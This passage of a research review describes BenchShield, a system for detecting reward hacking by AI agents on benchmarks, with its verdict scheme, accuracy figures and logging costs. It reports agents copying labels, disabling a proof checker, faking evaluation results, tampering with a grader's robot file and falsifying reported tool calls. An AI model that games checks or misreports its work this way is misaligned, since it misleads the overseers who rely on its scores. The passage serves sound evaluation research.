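5. A crash, timeout or unreadable result counts as a failure.
6. Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak protected information or carry old state into later runs.
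7. An accepted result means what the benchmark intended it to mean.

The copied entity-resolution labels broke conditions 1 and 7, while the Lean proof that switched off its checker broke conditions 2, 3 and 7.

For each task, BenchShield uses a configuration that specifies how the conditions apply. For entity resolution, the configuration marks the billing records as open to the agent, the labels as forbidden, and the file of customer groups as the only permitted submission. It also includes a question for a reviewer about whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them.

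BenchShield checks conditions 1 to 6 from the events it records. Condition 7 depends on the purpose of the task, so BenchShield gives questions like this to a team of model judges. Each judge sees only the evidence for its own question. A judge's label can affect the verdict but can't alter the recorded events.

Zheng and colleagues also wrote conditions 1 to 6 as a formal model and used a program to search its possible states. They tested whether a safe set-up can ever reach a forbidden state and whether an honest agent can still finish the task. The search checks the model's logic, but it can't show that a real container enforces the rules.

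Before a run starts, BenchShield looks for ways that hidden information or the agent's influence could reach the score. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, five attempts together found 77% of the complete exploit routes that people had identified in earlier runs, compared with 23% for an older scanner called BenchJack. BenchShield named the exact channel an exploit used only 43% of the time.

### Four verdicts

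BenchShield reports its verdict separately from the run's score:

- **Checked:** the required evidence is present and shows no violation.
- **VectorExposed:** the task left a shortcut open, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the evidence shows that the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- **Inconclusive:** evidence is missing or contradictory, or BenchShield doesn't support the set-up.

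Zheng and colleagues distinguish between a shortcut being open to an agent and the agent using it, so that BenchShield doesn't count a fault in the task against an honest agent. If BenchShield just marked the honest run as clean, the benchmark's maintainers might not learn about the shortcut.

### What the labelled runs contain

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators independently reviewed each trajectory, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They found reward hacking in 314 trajectories (69%), 80 of which contained more than one separate exploit.

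The paper presents the 69% figure as confirmation of the scale of the problem, but it is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers kept only runs with complete records and some of the agents had instructions to cheat. Of the 456 trajectories, 383 came from the Terminal-Bench 3.0 maintainers' own checks.

The annotators found that the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success 76% of the way through, usually after some legitimate work. This fits Gui's finding that agents tend to look for the fix once they get stuck, although an agent instructed to cheat may follow a different pattern. An investigator who reads only the start of a trajectory and the final answer could easily miss the exploit.

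Many exploits had several steps. In the most common sequence, the agent gained control of something that belonged to the grader, and the score then came from a source the agent could influence. The benchmarks' ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score, which is a good reason to record what enters and leaves the grader.

### BenchShield's accuracy

To test the verdicts, Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks and planned three runs of each. One run executed the task's reference solution. In another, an agent received guidance on solving the task honestly while a shortcut was still available. The third replayed the tool calls from a known exploit. Thirty-six of the 180 planned runs were impossible or wouldn't start, which left 144.

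| Run | Total | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, shortcut open | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| All runs | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96.0%) were correct. Counting the inconclusive runs as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%. It wrongly flagged three honest agents. In two exploit runs, it detected the open shortcut in the task but not the agent's use of it.

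These runs were probably easier to judge than ordinary ones, because a reference solution gives little reason for suspicion and the honest agents had help staying honest. The replayed exploits were already known, so the test can't show how well BenchShield would detect a new kind.

### Why a trajectory-only judge scored 36.4%

Zheng and colleagues contrast the 96.0% with the performance of a model judge that saw only the task description, the trajectory and the outcome. The judge was right about whether a run involved reward hacking 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its majority answer over three trials missed 65% of the reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The paper gives the sample as 40 trajectories from 26 tasks, but those two percentages fit a sample of 40 reward hacks and 40 honest runs better.

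Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information for reliable detection, but other results contradict this. METR's best judge caught 87% of reward hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and GPT-5.4-mini made very few mistakes on RewardHackBench. A weak model doesn't explain the difference, because Zheng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, the best judge on HackBench.

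How researchers found their examples probably explains part of it. METR found many of its examples by searching the trajectories, so its collection over-represents hacks visible in the text. Zheng and colleagues' annotators could also consult the grader's code and the outcome records. They report that they could settle some failed attempts only because those records had survived, and a judge without the records would be at a disadvantage there.

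The instructions also matter. The RewardHackBench judge had detailed rules for the kinds of cheating found there, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe asking only for a yes-or-no label and a reason. CAISI's reviewer models often labeled legitimate discoveries as cheating until they received the intended solution, which may help explain the many false accusations here.

A judge with no useful information would be right about half the time if the two kinds of run were equally common. This judge scored well below 50%, which suggests that something in the trajectories misled it or that it defined reward hacking differently from the annotators. For example, it might have cleared agents whose attempts failed, while the annotators counted failed attempts as reward hacking.

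The two accuracy figures come from different samples, and the judge had to answer every time, while BenchShield could return an inconclusive verdict. The gap of 60 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much infrastructure records help. Measuring that would require giving the same judge the same 144 runs with and without the records, and letting it decline to answer in both cases.

### Cheating inside a permitted file

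BenchShield itself sometimes has to rely on the trajectory. In one task, an agent was asked to extract mathematics problems from PDFs, write a program to grade answers to them, and report how well a small language model answered them. The agent's grading program memorised the visible examples and, for other problems, searched the memory of the program that called it for the expected verdict. The agent also made up the language model's results from the correct answers.

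The agent had written only the files the task asked for, so the recorded events showed no violation of conditions 1 to 6. A model judge identified the cheating by comparing the contents of those files, and the edits that produced them, with the purpose of the task.

The robot-planning program that reduced the robot's mass to almost nothing caused a similar problem. The robot's file changed only after the agent's run, when the grader executed the agent's program. The final program hadn't survived, so the model judge had to read the agent's edits in the trajectory. One edit corrected a file path so that the tampering function could find the robot's file during grading, so the tampering is very unlikely to have been an accident.

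### What BenchShield cannot establish

BenchShield observes the grader's side of a run more directly than the agent's. The agent works inside a container, and BenchShield gets its record of the agent's commands and edits from the tool calls that the agent's software reports. It extracts file names and web addresses from each command, and it won't give a clean verdict if it can't interpret a command. But if the reported tool calls were false, as in some of the July trajectories, BenchShield could record an action that never happened. It also can't detect some direct network connections.

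Separating the agent from the grader prevents many exploits. Zheng and colleagues worked out which exploits in their labelled runs each of six isolation measures would have blocked. Running the grader in a separate environment would have closed the exploit routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for each of conditions 1 to 4. Blocking the network would have done so in only 2%, because most exploits in this collection were local. A network block would presumably matter much more on SWE-bench Pro, where Cursor found that Opus 4.8 took most of its retrieved fixes from the web.

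None of the six measures helped with condition 5 or 7. Condition 5 depends on how the grader handles errors, which its developers can fix. Condition 7 is harder to fix because copied and inferred answers can reach the grader in the same permitted file. Someone still has to judge how the agent produced the answer and whether the task allowed that method.

BenchShield also works only on tasks converted to BenchFlow's format, and it relies on the host machine and container software to report correctly.

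### Cost and privacy

Recording events takes few resources compared with interpreting them. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, their full system used about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. At the prices they assume, posting the hashes for 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network but $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before allowing it.

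BenchShield can check conditions 1 to 6 in under two minutes without using a model. With the model judges added, the cost is $5 to $10 per run, so benchmark operators might run the basic check on every submission and use the judges only for cases that need them.

A complete log may contain customer data, passwords or private messages. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key, so the operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. This protection depends on the operator choosing which keys to release. If a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole group of events, every event in that group becomes readable.

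*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that lets an operator erase personal data without breaking the hash chain. The chain covers a hash of the data and the decision the system made, so the records still verify after the operator deletes the encrypted data. An investigator could prove that the system allowed a particular action, but might no longer be able to read what the action contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that erasing data by destroying keys may not always satisfy the EU's data protection law.

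The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Yue Zhao and colleagues, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute about an agent's actions, or who must write them.
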